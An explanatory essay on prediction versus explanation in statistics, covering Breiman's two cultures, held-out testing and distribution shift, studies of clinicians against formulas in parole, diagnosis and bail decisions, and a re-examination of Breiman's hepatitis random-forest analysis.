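# Prediction without explanation: the two cultures of statistical modelling and how far accurate prediction can be trusted

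## Two ways of modelling data and what a prediction test measures

A statistical model is a mathematical rule, fitted to recorded cases, that relates some measured quantities to others. People build such models to predict outcomes or to explain what causes them, and these two purposes are easy to confuse. A bank, for example, wants to predict which borrowers will stop paying, while a medical researcher wants to know what makes patients ill. A model that predicts very well can still be useless for identifying causes.

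The American statistician Leo Breiman criticised his own profession over this difference in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (Breiman, 2001). He described two "cultures" of data analysis and complained that statisticians worked almost entirely in the one that starts by assuming a process that produced the data. He thought they should more often treat that process as unknown and judge a model by how well it predicts.

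Breiman spent seven years as an academic probability theorist, then resigned and worked for thirteen years as a freelance consultant before joining the statistics department at Berkeley in 1980. While he was still consulting, he described a new prediction method to a friend from that department, who first asked what his model for the data was. Breiman didn't have one and didn't think he needed one.

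### Nature as a box

Breiman pictured nature as a box that takes in inputs *x*, such as a patient's blood tests, and produces an output *y*, such as whether the patient survives. An analyst who has records of *x* and *y* may want to predict *y* for future values of *x*, or to learn how nature connects the two, which Breiman called information.

The data modelling culture fills the box with a stated random process. Linear regression is the standard example:

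$$y = b_0 + \sum_{m=1}^{M} b_m x_m + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Here each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise from a bell-shaped distribution. The analyst estimates the weights $b_m$ from the data and then treats them as facts about the world, taking a large $b_3$ to mean that the third input matters. Such a model is called a data model. Its users accept or reject it by running goodness-of-fit tests, which check whether the assumed process could plausibly have produced the data, and by examining the residuals, the gaps between fitted and recorded values.

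The algorithmic culture looks for any function *f*(*x*), however complicated, whose results are close to *y*, without specifying what happens inside the box. It measures success by accuracy on new cases. Breiman's examples were neural networks and decision trees. A decision tree reaches its prediction through a branching series of yes–no questions. He guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture and 2% to the algorithmic one. Bradley Efron, a Stanford statistician who commented on the paper, thought 2% was too low, at least around Stanford.

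Breiman's main objection to data models was that conclusions drawn from them are about the model's mechanism, and apply to nature only if the model resembles it. He recalled a study of sex discrimination in university salaries that fitted a linear regression with 25 other variables and found a statistically significant coefficient for gender. Readers took this as strong evidence of discrimination, though nobody had asked whether a linear process could have produced the salaries. He also did not trust the usual checks to catch such a mistake. When he simulated data with seven inputs and a controlled amount of curvature, standard tests failed to reject a straight-line model until the curvature was extreme. Several models can also pass the same checks but differ on which inputs matter, which he called the Rashomon effect.

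The two cultures are less distinct than Breiman suggested. In *Bridging Breiman's Brook*, Mentch and Hooker (2021) point out that "output equals some unknown function of the inputs, plus noise" is already a data model, and that Breiman kept confusing data models in general with parametric ones, whose shape the analyst fixes in advance apart from a few numbers. Their objection seems right. The difference in how much the analyst assumes is one of degree, but the cultures differ more sharply in how the analyst checks the result.

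### Ozone and chlorine

Breiman traced his views to his consulting work and described two projects in detail, both for the US Environmental Protection Agency in the 1970s.

The first project concerned smog in Los Angeles. On the worst days, officials told government workers not to drive and kept children off the playgrounds. These warnings went out in the morning, and the agency wanted to issue them twelve hours earlier. Weekday traffic hardly varied, so total emissions were about constant and the next day's ozone depended on the weather of the preceding days. Breiman's team had seven years of readings on more than 450 meteorological variables. They built their predictor on the first five years and kept the last two to estimate its accuracy. They ran large linear regressions, discarded weak variables, added squares and interactions of those that remained, and removed weak terms again. The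 project failed because the final predictor raised too many false alarms. Breiman regretted that he could not retry it with the tools of 2001, though he offered no evidence that they would have done better.

The second project went well. The agency sampled thousands of compounds a year for possible toxicity. A machine could cheaply record a compound's mass spectrum, which shows how much of the compound breaks into fragments of each weight. But a trained chemist needed a long time to work out the compound's structure from the spectrum. Many toxic compounds contain halogens such as chlorine, so the agency asked whether a computer could detect chlorine from the spectrum alone. Breiman randomly split 30,000 compounds of known structure into 25,000 for building the predictor and 5,000 for testing it.

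Standard methods worked poorly because spectra differ in length between compounds. He instead used a decision tree, drawing on a set of 1,500 yes–no questions that could be answered for a spectrum of any length. The tree was 95% accurate both on compounds with chlorine and on those without it.

The chlorine detector depended on knowledge of chemistry. Breiman's team first researched the hallmarks that chlorine leaves in a mass spectrum, then based the 1,500 questions on them. The tree contained no model of how molecules break apart, but people who knew something about that process had chosen the questions it could use.

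### What the test measures

Both projects relied on a held-out test. Suppose that an analyst has built a predictor φ, and that a loss function *L* scores its mistakes, say 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one. The quantity of interest is the average loss over all the cases that might ever arrive:

$$E\,[\,L(Y, \varphi(X))\,]$$

Breiman called this the infinite test set error, and machine learning researchers call it the generalisation error. Nobody can compute it directly. The error on the cases used to build the model is a poor guide, because a flexible enough model can fit the accidents of those cases (overfitting) and look far more accurate than it is. So the analyst sets some cases aside, builds the model without them, and then counts its mistakes on them, as Breiman did with his 5,000 compounds. With that many independent cases and an accuracy of 95%, chance would typically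 shift the estimate by about 0.3 percentage points.

When data are scarce, cross-validation uses the same cases for fitting and testing, in different rounds. To measure a decision tree's error on 699 breast-cancer cases, Breiman left out a random tenth, grew a tree on the rest, counted its mistakes on the tenth he had left out, and repeated this a hundred times. The average error was 5.9%.

Either method can go wrong if used carelessly. Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring at the company Fair, Isaac and commented on Breiman's paper, admitted that analysts in industry and universities sometimes look at the test cases while adjusting their models, which biases the result.

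A deeper limit is that both methods assume the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each case is a separate draw from one unchanging source, like repeated rolls of the same die. Breiman wrote that this is the only assumption in the theory of algorithmic models. Some methods need only a weaker condition, exchangeability, under which the order of the cases does not matter. Ozone readings can violate independence because two consecutive days often share the same stagnant air. A random split would put one day from many such pairs in the training set and the other in the test set, so the predictor would be tested on days nearly identical to those it was trained on. Breiman avoided most of this problem by splitting the data by year, which also came closer to the real task of forecasting future days.

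The other half of the assumption fails when the source itself changes, so that the model is applied to cases that differ from those used to build or test it. This is called distribution shift. An ozone predictor fitted while traffic was steady would make poor predictions in a month when half the cars stayed at home, even if it had passed its test perfectly. If *P* is the source of the test cases and *Q* is the source of the cases that arrive in use, a held-out test estimates the average loss under *P*, but the user faces the average loss under *Q*. More test cases from *P* make the estimate more precise but don't bring it any closer to the loss under *Q*.

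Hoadley knew this from business. He wrote that a test sample is usually a random part of the current population, and that "things do change". Fair, Isaac rebuilt some of its core products every 18 to 24 months, and its analysts limited the weight of any single variable in case its meaning changed. For one large credit model, Hoadley also had test samples taken one, two and three years later, which is rare. The model beat a smaller, more traditional one on all of them. This is much better evidence that the model would last than any random split could give.

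Breiman accepted the point. He replied that a model that is accurate in one context needs changes to stay accurate in another, and that analysts should rebuild it using data from the new context. This advice is practical for credit card lenders, who learn within months which borrowers have fallen behind, but it does not help someone who must decide before any data from the new context exist.

### Cox's reply

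The most searching comment on the paper, by the British statistician David Cox, centred on that gap. Breiman had listed Cox's model of survival times among statisticians' default choices, and Cox replied that this picture of mainstream statistics was partly a caricature, though a thought-provoking one. He preferred to start from a question or a scientific hypothesis rather than from data. He also suspected that weak data and poor design limit most conclusions more than weak analysis does, so he doubted that better-fitting models would usually make up for a study's flaws.

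He did think that the ability to predict in new contexts was the best test of a theory. He also accepted, "somewhat against the grain", that a black box with no account of the underlying process is sometimes the better choice when the cases to be predicted are directly similar to those in the data. He suggested short-term economic forecasting and real-time flood forecasting as examples. The important questions are then whether the predictor stays stable in use and how often it needs recalibrating.

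But Cox added that much prediction "is under quite different conditions from the data". His examples were the future course in the United Kingdom of variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, the fatal brain disease linked to infected beef, and the effect on cancer rates in the United States of cutting the medical use of X-rays by 10%. He argued that in such cases prediction becomes more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process and links to other sources of information, and that success on the data set in hand becomes an increasingly unhelpful goal.

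His first example is about how an epidemic will continue beyond the stages already recorded. His second is about what would happen if people intervened, which requires knowledge of cause and effect. He did not make this difference explicit. A model could predict cancer very accurately from patients' X-ray records because doctors X-ray people they already suspect of being ill, but it would not show what effect fewer X-rays would have.

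Breiman quoted this passage in his rejoinder and wrote, "I agree." He had already written that he was "not against data models per se", and he now allowed that a simple data model may be the right tool when scientists know the mechanism well, or when a decision cannot wait for enough data. But he thought Cox gave algorithmic models too small a role. He considered flood and economic forecasts among their less interesting successes, and thought Cox had passed over whole fields, such as pattern recognition, in which they were fundamental. Efron's comment suggests that the two men may have had different uses of models in mind. He observed that the post office is happy with any method that reads handwritten addresses correctly, whereas most statistical surveys are ultimately meant to find causes.

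A model based on an understanding of the underlying process can still mislead if that understanding is wrong. *Statistical Modeling: Returning to its roots* (2021), a commentary by a Cambridge statistician, gives an example from the first months of COVID-19, when researchers favoured models that follow people through stages of infection. These models described a mechanism in detail, but early outbreak data were not enough to estimate all of their parameters, so analysts plugged in rough values for some and ignored the uncertainty. A group at Oxford set the share of the population at risk of severe disease at 0.1% and concluded that half the United Kingdom might have caught the virus by 19 March 2020. Data from China and Italy already pointed to a death rate among the infected well above 0.1%.

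### The argument after 2001

Linguists and computer scientists have had a version of the same dispute about language. At a symposium at MIT in 2011, the linguist Noam Chomsky objected to statistical models of language because their builders counted it as success to approximate "unanalyzed data", which he thought was a new notion of success in the history of science. In his reply, *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, the computer scientist Peter Norvig identified Breiman's algorithmic culture as Chomsky's real target, and argued that engineering success is evidence, though not proof, that a model has got something right. He also tested Chomsky's famous pair of nonsense sentences, "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse, of which only the first is grammatical. A crude statistical model trained on books printed before 1955 rated the first about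 10,000 times as probable as the second. This is evidence against Chomsky's older claim that such models cannot separate the two, but it does little to answer his complaint about explanation, because the model's success does not explain how a speaker tells them apart.

The dispute among statisticians later cooled. When the journal *Observational Studies* reprinted Breiman's paper with new commentaries in 2021, Mentch and Hooker reported that test error had become commonplace in statistical publications and that their students were puzzled that anyone had found the paper controversial. Gelman (2021), in *Reflections on Breiman's Two Cultures of Statistical Modeling*, thought Breiman was right about open-ended prediction for complex problems but wrong to dismiss Bayesian methods, which people can use for prediction without believing the fitted model is true. In his view, the central task was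 still to generalise to new cases and new scenarios, where there is typically no "data mechanism" and where cross-validation is harder if the data have structure. Baiocchi and Rodu (2021), in *Reasoning Using Data*, renamed Breiman's second culture "outcome reasoning" and discussed it alongside reasoning from models and the kind of reasoning that randomised trials and proper sampling support.

Research on the random forest, Breiman's own favourite method, produced the most awkward finding for his side. A random forest combines the votes of many partly randomised decision trees. Mentch and Hooker describe work in which adding columns of pure noise to the inputs sometimes made the predictions markedly more accurate. A significance test will then correctly show that the noise columns improve prediction, even though they have no connection with the outcome. The gain came from how the algorithm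 works, so an analyst who took it as evidence that the model reflected the real process would have been misled.

Economists are still debating this. In *Predictive economics*, Pereira (2025) defends accurate prediction as a legitimate scientific aim in its own right, with applications from tax audits to unemployment forecasts, but concedes that an objection Robert Lucas raised in 1976 has force. A model that ignores the structure of an economy may fail when the policy regime changes, particularly if people adapt their behaviour to the new rules. This is Cox's second case with the further difficulty that the people whose behaviour is predicted can respond to whatever the government does with the prediction.

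## Clinicians against formulas: parole, diagnosis and the broken leg

Long before Breiman's paper, psychologists were arguing about whether an experienced professional who studies a person's case can predict that person's behaviour better than a simple formula can. The American psychologist Paul Meehl set out the question in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Parole is one of the oldest settings in which researchers have tested it.

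In Pennsylvania in the late 1970s, prisoners with a maximum sentence of two years or more came up for parole after serving half of it. An interviewer read reports from the prison staff and a case analyst, met the prisoner, and made a recommendation to the parole board. The interviewer also rated the prisoner's prospects under supervision, risk of future crime, risk of dangerous crime and potential for assault. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a study by J. S. Carroll and four colleagues that compared these ratings with what happened in the year after release. Interviewers saw 1,035 prisoners between October 1977 and May 1978. The board made a final decision in 743 cases, granted parole in 84.7%, and departed from the interviewer's recommendation only once.

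Within a year the board counted about a quarter of the parolees as failures, for reasons that ranged from new crimes to technical violations of parole. The interviewers' ratings barely predicted these outcomes. The largest correlation between any rating and any outcome was 0.06, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula with three inputs (type of offence, number of convictions, and violations of prison rules in the last year inside) reached 0.22, which is also poor, since it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in outcomes. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the formula's result. With three inputs and some 630 parolees, chance alone would account for about 0.5% of the variation, or somewhat more if the researchers picked the three from a longer list. The interviewers did better among parolees convicted of new offences, where their ratings of assault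 potential had a correlation of 0.27 with the seriousness of the crime, but whether the parolee had ever used heroin had a correlation of 0.45 with it.

Nobody could observe what the refused prisoners would have done on parole. If the interviewers had correctly identified the worst risks and kept them in prison, their ratings would look less useful among the people released. Dawes and colleagues dismissed this objection because critics had no data to support it and had to invent a new excuse for each study. That is a fair complaint about how critics treated the whole literature, but it doesn't settle the Pennsylvania case, where the board refused parole to about 15%.

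### Gathering facts and combining them

Meehl distinguished gathering facts about a case from combining them into a prediction. In clinical prediction, someone weighs the facts in their head or talks them over in a meeting. In mechanical prediction, also called statistical or actuarial prediction, a fixed rule always turns the same facts into the same prediction. Either method can use any kind of fact. A nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn can be coded as a number and used in a formula, and psychologists often interpret test scores by judgment.

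In a 1941 study, a researcher named Wittman built a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some items were fairly objective, such as how long the psychosis had lasted, while others depended on Freudian interpretation, such as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character. Wittman chose the weights by judgement, guided by earlier studies. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) gives the results for five grades of outcome. Over all 343 patients, they work out to about 81% correct for the scale and 45% for the psychiatric staff. The scale's success shows that the psychiatrists' impressions contained useful information and that the staff used it poorly when they predicted in conference, but it is not evidence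 for the Freudian theory of character.

Dawes and colleagues report a similar result from a 1972 study by Einhorn. Pathologists examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then usually fatal, and rated nine features of each slide as well as the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine feature ratings predicted survival modestly well.

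Meehl wanted researchers to give both methods the same data and to guard against overfitting. Most did guard against overfitting, but many gave the two methods different data, usually to the clinician's advantage. In Sarbin's 1943 comparison of predictions of first-year college grades, the equation used only an aptitude score and the high-school record. The counsellors had both of these plus personality and interest inventories, an eight-page form about the student's life, and an interview. Their predictions were as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

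A result like Sarbin's is strong because the clinicians lost despite having more information than the formula. When clinicians with more information win, the result is harder to interpret, since the extra facts could explain it. In one intensive care study, a doctor who had examined the patients predicted their outcomes better than the APACHE-II scoring system. Dawes and colleagues noted that a later version of the system did better than such judgements at predicting which patients would survive to leave hospital.

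### What the meta-analyses found

Grove and Meehl describe a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) of research on health and human behaviour published in English since the 1920s. It included 136 studies with 617 comparisons. Grove's team used the median difference within each study so that studies with many comparisons would not dominate the results. They excluded studies in which clinicians and formulas made predictions about different people, because clinicians who are allowed to skip hard cases will look more accurate than they are. They counted one method as better only if the gap in accuracy was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct.

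By this standard, the formula did better in 64 studies, the clinician did better in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. Grove and colleagues published the full analysis in 2000 and found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. The eight exceptions had no obvious feature in common, and clinicians' training and experience made little difference to how they compared with formulas.

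*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) covered only predictions by mental health practitioners, drawing on 67 studies from 56 years of research. In the 48 comparisons that met its strictest criteria, statistical methods were 13% more accurate. The formula was more accurate in 52% of those comparisons and the clinician in 10%, while accuracy was similar in the other 38%. The two meta-analyses probably share many studies, so the second is only partly independent confirmation of the first.

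Grove and Meehl thought the many ties should count in favour of the formula because formulas are usually cheaper, but lower cost is not evidence of greater accuracy. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout turned the findings into a "Golden Rule" that, given the same evidence, formulas predict social outcomes at least as reliably as experts and typically more so. There is very good support for "at least as reliably". "Typically more so" goes a little beyond Grove's count, in which formulas clearly won slightly less than half the time, although clinicians in many of the tied studies had information that the formulas lacked.

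An apparent difference in accuracy can also reflect a difference in caution. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) compared formulas for diagnosis with doctors' judgement and concluded that the differences probably came from different thresholds for calling a case positive. A doctor who orders more tests will miss fewer sick people but alarm more healthy ones. Whether that is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, which a single accuracy figure doesn't take into account.

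### Formulas with equal weights

Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that even crude formulas, including ones that give every input the same weight, beat experts. The oldest example is also about parole. For a 1928 report to the Illinois parole board, the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age, type of offence and work history, and counted how many were favourable. Grove and Meehl put the sample at 3,000 men, a thousand from each of three prisons. Recht (2025) reports in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

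Burgess also compared his tally with the judgements of prison psychiatrists. Grove and Meehl write that the psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. Recht's figures for two of the psychiatrists are less one-sided. The tally was right for 86% of the men it marked as likely to succeed, while the psychiatrists were right for 85% and 80%. For men marked as likely to fail, the tally was right for 51% and the psychiatrists for 30% and 51%. In both accounts the tally compared well with the psychiatrists, and it made a prediction for every man, while they left many undecided.

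It seems odd that the weights should matter so little. The reason is that the inputs to such formulas tend to rise and fall together. Take two inputs, measured on the same scale, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. One formula gives the first input twice the weight of the second, and another weights them equally. The correlation between the two formulas' predictions is

$$\frac{4.5}{\sqrt{7 \times 3}} \approx 0.98$$

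so they rank people in almost the same order. What matters much more is choosing relevant inputs and knowing whether each makes the outcome more or less likely, which is where expert knowledge comes in. Breiman's chlorine detector also relied on experts to choose its inputs.

Equal weights have another advantage when a formula moves to a new clinic. Fitted weights partly reflect peculiarities of the place where they were fitted. Grove and Meehl argue that if the best weights differ a lot between two clinics, an equal-weight formula will usually do better in each than the formula fitted to the other. In their meta-analysis, however, the best results came from formulas with fitted weights, and simple unweighted sums did less well.

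Experts can choose good inputs but predict worse than a crude sum of them, because they use something like a formula and add noise to it. Dawes and colleagues split an expert's judgement into three parts: one that a weighted sum of the inputs can reproduce, a consistent remainder that might reflect intuition or an eye for patterns, and random inconsistency. In the studies they reviewed, only the first part correlated with the outcome.

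### The broken leg

Meehl accepted that clinicians have real insights. In his best-known example, which Recht retells, an actuarial table gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday, because he goes on 90% of Fridays. This Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows that will put the chance near zero, but a table based on past Fridays has no entry for it. Psychologists now use "broken leg" for any rare, decisive fact that a formula omits.

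Meehl accepted that a clinician might be good at spotting such facts, but his book ends by saying that "always the actuary will have the final word". He insisted that someone count how often a clinician is right when saying that a case is different, and that people ignore the clinician if that record is still worse than the table's.

Overrides can easily go wrong, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no predictions in 1,000 cases, so overriding it means reversing its answer. Ten of the cases are true broken legs. The formula is right in 5% of those 10 and 85% of the other 990, for a total of 842 correct predictions.

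| What the expert overrides | Change in correct predictions | Total correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0 | 842 |
| Only the 10 broken legs | +9 | 851 |
| The 10 broken legs and 90 ordinary cases | +9 − 63 = −54 | 788 |

The loss comes from the 90 ordinary cases, where the formula was right 76.5 times on average and reversing its answers leaves only 13.5 correct. Reversing *n* predictions changes the number correct by *n*(1 − 2*h*), where *h* is the formula's accuracy in the cases the expert picks, so overrides help only if *h* is below one half. With these numbers, about 44% of the cases an expert overrides must be real broken legs for the overrides to break even.

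The example assumes that the 90 ordinary cases are a random selection. An expert with some feel for where the formula goes wrong would lose less accuracy by overriding it. The example also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a mistake about a broken leg did more than seven times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, even the expert who overrides 100 cases would do more good than harm. A doctor who overrules a reassuring score because one symptom suggests a heart attack may therefore be acting sensibly, even if the symptom is usually a false alarm.

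Dawes and colleagues would rather include facts like the broken leg in the formula. If clinicians think a fact matters, researchers can record it and test whether it helps predict the outcome. This works for facts that come up often, but it helps less if the 10 exceptions in 1,000 cases have ten different causes, because each cause is then too rare for anyone to estimate its effect.

Dawes once looked for exceptions at the University of Oregon, where the psychology faculty planned to screen applicants for graduate study by grades and test scores. He told the admissions committee that they would see only applicants who had passed the screen, then secretly included some who had failed it but seemed to him to have a particular strength. None of his colleagues noticed, and none rated any of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. Whatever special strength a low scorer had,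 some higher scorer had a comparable one. The experiment showed that the screen matched the committee's own choices, but it did not test whether the rejected applicants would have done well.

### What happens when people override

The few early experiments on overrides were not encouraging. Goldberg gave experts a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis in personality test profiles, and their judgements were less accurate than the rule alone. In 1986, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to pick past winners of a most valuable player award in baseball and told them, correctly, that choosing the player whose team finished higher would be right 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. Both groups would have done better by always following it.

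The best evidence from real decisions concerns bail. In the United States, judges often receive a risk score that predicts whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before trial, with a recommendation to release or detain. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied how judges in a large mid-Atlantic city departed from these recommendations. As in the Pennsylvania research, nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released.

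The economists solved this by using the court's more or less random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges released many defendants whom strict judges would have detained. Comparing lenient judges with strict ones let the economists estimate how often all defendants below a given risk score would misbehave if released. They then asked what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge did, starting with the lowest scores. Holding the share fixed matters because a judge who releases more people will see more misconduct even if she picks them well.

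On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. The method relies on extrapolating from one judge's releases to another's, but the results were similar across several ways of extrapolating and several definitions of misconduct.

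The successful 10% of judges come closest to Meehl's clinician who can spot a broken leg. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and for similar-looking defendants, so their success probably came from facts that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less successful judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after someone else was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, although such an arrest, however vivid, has almost no bearing on the next defendant.

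Judges can also override recommendations for reasons other than prediction. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), the same three economists found that just before an election, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. A recommendation can also affect a decision by making one choice easier to defend. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without a recommendation. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

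Evidence from other fields is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of hiring in which managers who often overrode a test's recommendations ended up with worse employees, and another in which most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had no measurable justification. But they also cite a finding that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they know more. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI systems. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, with losses mainly in tasks that involved making decisions. Combining the two tended to help when people alone were more accurate than the AI system and to hurt when the system was more accurate. This roughly fits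 the broken-leg arithmetic, because reversing a weak predictor's answers turns fewer correct answers into wrong ones.

### Is the contest rigged?

Recht, a computer scientist, accepts the evidence but thinks the way Meehl set up the comparison largely decides the result. Meehl considered only questions with a short list of possible answers, data that a machine can process, and predictions judged by their average success. Recht argues that under these conditions statistical prediction is more accurate "almost by definition".

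His argument starts with a penalty *S*(*p*, *y*) for predicting *p* when the outcome is *y*, where *y* is 1 if, say, a parolee reoffends and 0 otherwise. The aim is to make the average penalty over *N* people as small as possible. Let $n_x$ be the number of people with the same recorded facts *x*, and $q_x$ the share of them who reoffend. If everyone with the same facts must get the same prediction *p*(*x*), the average penalty is

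$$S_{\text{avg}} = \sum_x \frac{n_x}{N}\Big[q_x\,S(p(x),1) + (1-q_x)\,S(p(x),0)\Big]$$

Once someone has chosen the penalty, the best prediction for each group depends only on $q_x$, the group's rate. With the Brier score, a common penalty equal to $(p-y)^2$, the best prediction is $q_x$ itself. If 30 of 100 people with a certain record reoffend, the best prediction for each of them is 0.3. The choice of measure therefore determines which prediction is best, which Recht calls "metrical determinism".

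The Brier score also penalises inconsistency. If a clinician's predictions for people with identical records vary for no good reason, the average penalty rises by the variance of those predictions. For example, if the true rate in such a group is 0.3, a clinician who predicts 0.1 for half its members and 0.5 for the other half has an average penalty 0.04 higher than one who predicts 0.3 for everyone.

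The mathematics is correct, but it proves less than "almost by definition" suggests. It describes the best possible prediction for someone who already knows every group's rate, while a real formula has to estimate those rates from past cases. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no factors allow more than two million combinations, and he had 3,000 parolees, so most groups were empty. He therefore assumed that only the number of favourable factors mattered. Recht's argument does not guarantee that this rough shortcut will beat a psychiatrist. It did well because the psychiatrists were not very good at the task, and researchers could learn that only by testing them.

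Recht's argument also applies only when the clinician and the rule have the same facts. If the clinician knows something more, the best prediction from all the facts can never be worse on average than the best prediction from the rule's facts alone. In most of the studies that Grove's team collected, the clinicians did have extra information, yet they seldom beat the rules. Under Recht's theory they could have won in those cases, so their failure is evidence about human judgement as well as about the rules.

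His criticism is stronger when applied to what the rules leave out. Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions, such as what is wrong in a patient's life, and the contest included none of these. Recht also objects that someone affected by a decision cares about their own case more than about the average. Grove and Meehl answered with an example in which a dictator makes you play Russian roulette once and lets you choose between a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers and a revolver with five. You would choose the first, even though you will play only once and the average over many games means nothing to you. The example is convincing for revolvers, because everyone agrees on how many bullets each one holds. But a parolee belongs to many groups at once, by age, offence, town or family, and each may have a different rate of reoffending. Grove and Meehl acknowledged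 that choosing among these groups is a real problem.

Recht also warns that formulas lose accuracy as populations change. Breiman would refit the formula, as would Dawes and colleagues, who pointed out that clinicians rarely keep systematic records of whether they were right.

A harder problem arises when a prediction is used to choose a treatment. Some clinicians objected that they wanted to change behaviour rather than predict it, and Grove and Meehl replied that choosing a treatment always relies on a prediction about what it will do. That is true, but most of these contests tested a different kind of prediction. In the Pennsylvania data, among parolees who reoffended, those with a history of heroin use committed more serious crimes. The data did not show whether drug treatment would have made those crimes less serious, the same difficulty as in Cox's X-ray example. The more successful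 bail judges were much more likely to order treatment or counselling as a condition of release, while the algorithm was limited to release or detention. Their defendants misbehaved less often, but the study could not establish how much of that was due to the treatment and how much to the judges' skill in choosing whom to release.

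## Breiman's hepatitis data: does the more accurate model also explain better?

A formula that predicted deaths better than doctors do would be useful even if nobody knew why it worked. Breiman made a stronger claim for algorithmic models, that the most accurate models also give the best information about how nature connects inputs to outputs. His main evidence was a set of records on 155 patients with hepatitis, 32 of whom died. Each record had 19 input variables, including the patient's age, symptoms and blood tests.

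Predicting that every patient will survive gives an error rate of 20.6%. Breiman first tried logistic regression, a data model that medical researchers often use for yes-or-no outcomes. It multiplies each input by a fitted weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. He tested it by cross-validation, as he did with the breast-cancer cases, and its average error rate over 100 runs was 17.4%. A random forest had an error rate of 12.3% in the same kind of test.

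### How a forest votes

The algorithm grows each of the 50 or 100 trees in a random forest from a random sample of the training patients, drawn with replacement, so some patients appear more than once and about a third are left out. At each branch it considers only a few randomly chosen variables and splits the patients on whichever one best separates deaths from survivals. The trees therefore make different mistakes. Each tree predicts whether a new patient will die or survive, and the forest predicts whichever outcome gets the most votes.

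Nobody can follow a vote among 100 trees, so Breiman measured the importance of each variable indirectly. For each tree, he took the patients left out of its sample and counted its mistakes on them. He then shuffled one variable among those patients, so that each kept their own record except for one value, which came from someone else. If the number of mistakes rose sharply, the forest relied on that variable. In general form, the permutation importance of variable *j* is

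$$VI_j = \sum_{i} \Big[ L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big) \Big]$$

where *L* is the loss, $x_i$ is patient *i*'s record, and $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is the same record with variable *j* shuffled.

### Two lists of important variables

For logistic regression, Breiman used the customary measure of importance, each variable's weight divided by its standard error. Variables 7 and 11 ranked highest. When he measured importance in the forest by shuffling, variables 12 and 17 ranked highest. He gave only the numbers, but the order of the columns in the public data file suggests that variable 7 is loss of appetite and 11 is spider-like blood vessels on the skin. Variable 12 would then be ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, and 17 would be the level of albumin, a protein made by the liver.

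He then refitted the models with only some of the variables:

| Variables used | Error of logistic regression | Error of random forest |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 19 | 17.4% | 12.3% |
| 7 and 11 | 22.9% | not reported |
| 12 alone | 15.7% | 14.3% |
| 17 alone | 19.3% | 14.3% |

Logistic regression with only variables 7 and 11 did worse than predicting that every patient would survive. A forest that used only variable 12 or only variable 17 was almost as accurate as the full forest, and using both variables was no better than using one.

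Variables 12 and 17 are highly correlated, so a model that already has one gains little from the other. Breiman used this to explain an earlier result. Peter Gregory of Stanford had analysed the same patients and picked out variables 6, 12, 14 and 19. In 1983 Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron repeated a similar analysis on 500 random resamples of the data. None of Gregory's four variables appeared in more than 60% of the results, and they concluded that nobody should take his list too seriously. Breiman replied that neither 12 nor 17 appeared often because including one in a model kept the other out. One or the other appeared in seven of the ten results that Diaconis and Efron had printed.

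Efron replied that one or the other of the pair had appeared in 60% of the resamples, but that variable 19, which records a tissue examination, had appeared in 59% by itself. The pair therefore hardly stood out in that analysis.

A more serious problem for Breiman is that, in the table, logistic regression was more accurate with variable 12 alone than with all 19 variables. Much of its poor result must therefore have come from estimating 19 weights with only 32 deaths, rather than from its assumptions about how the data arose. It would have been fairer to compare the forest with a logistic regression that dropped weak variables or shrank their weights within each training set. In his comment on the paper, Efron warned that new methods always look better than old ones, partly because researchers put less effort into tuning the "dull old standard".

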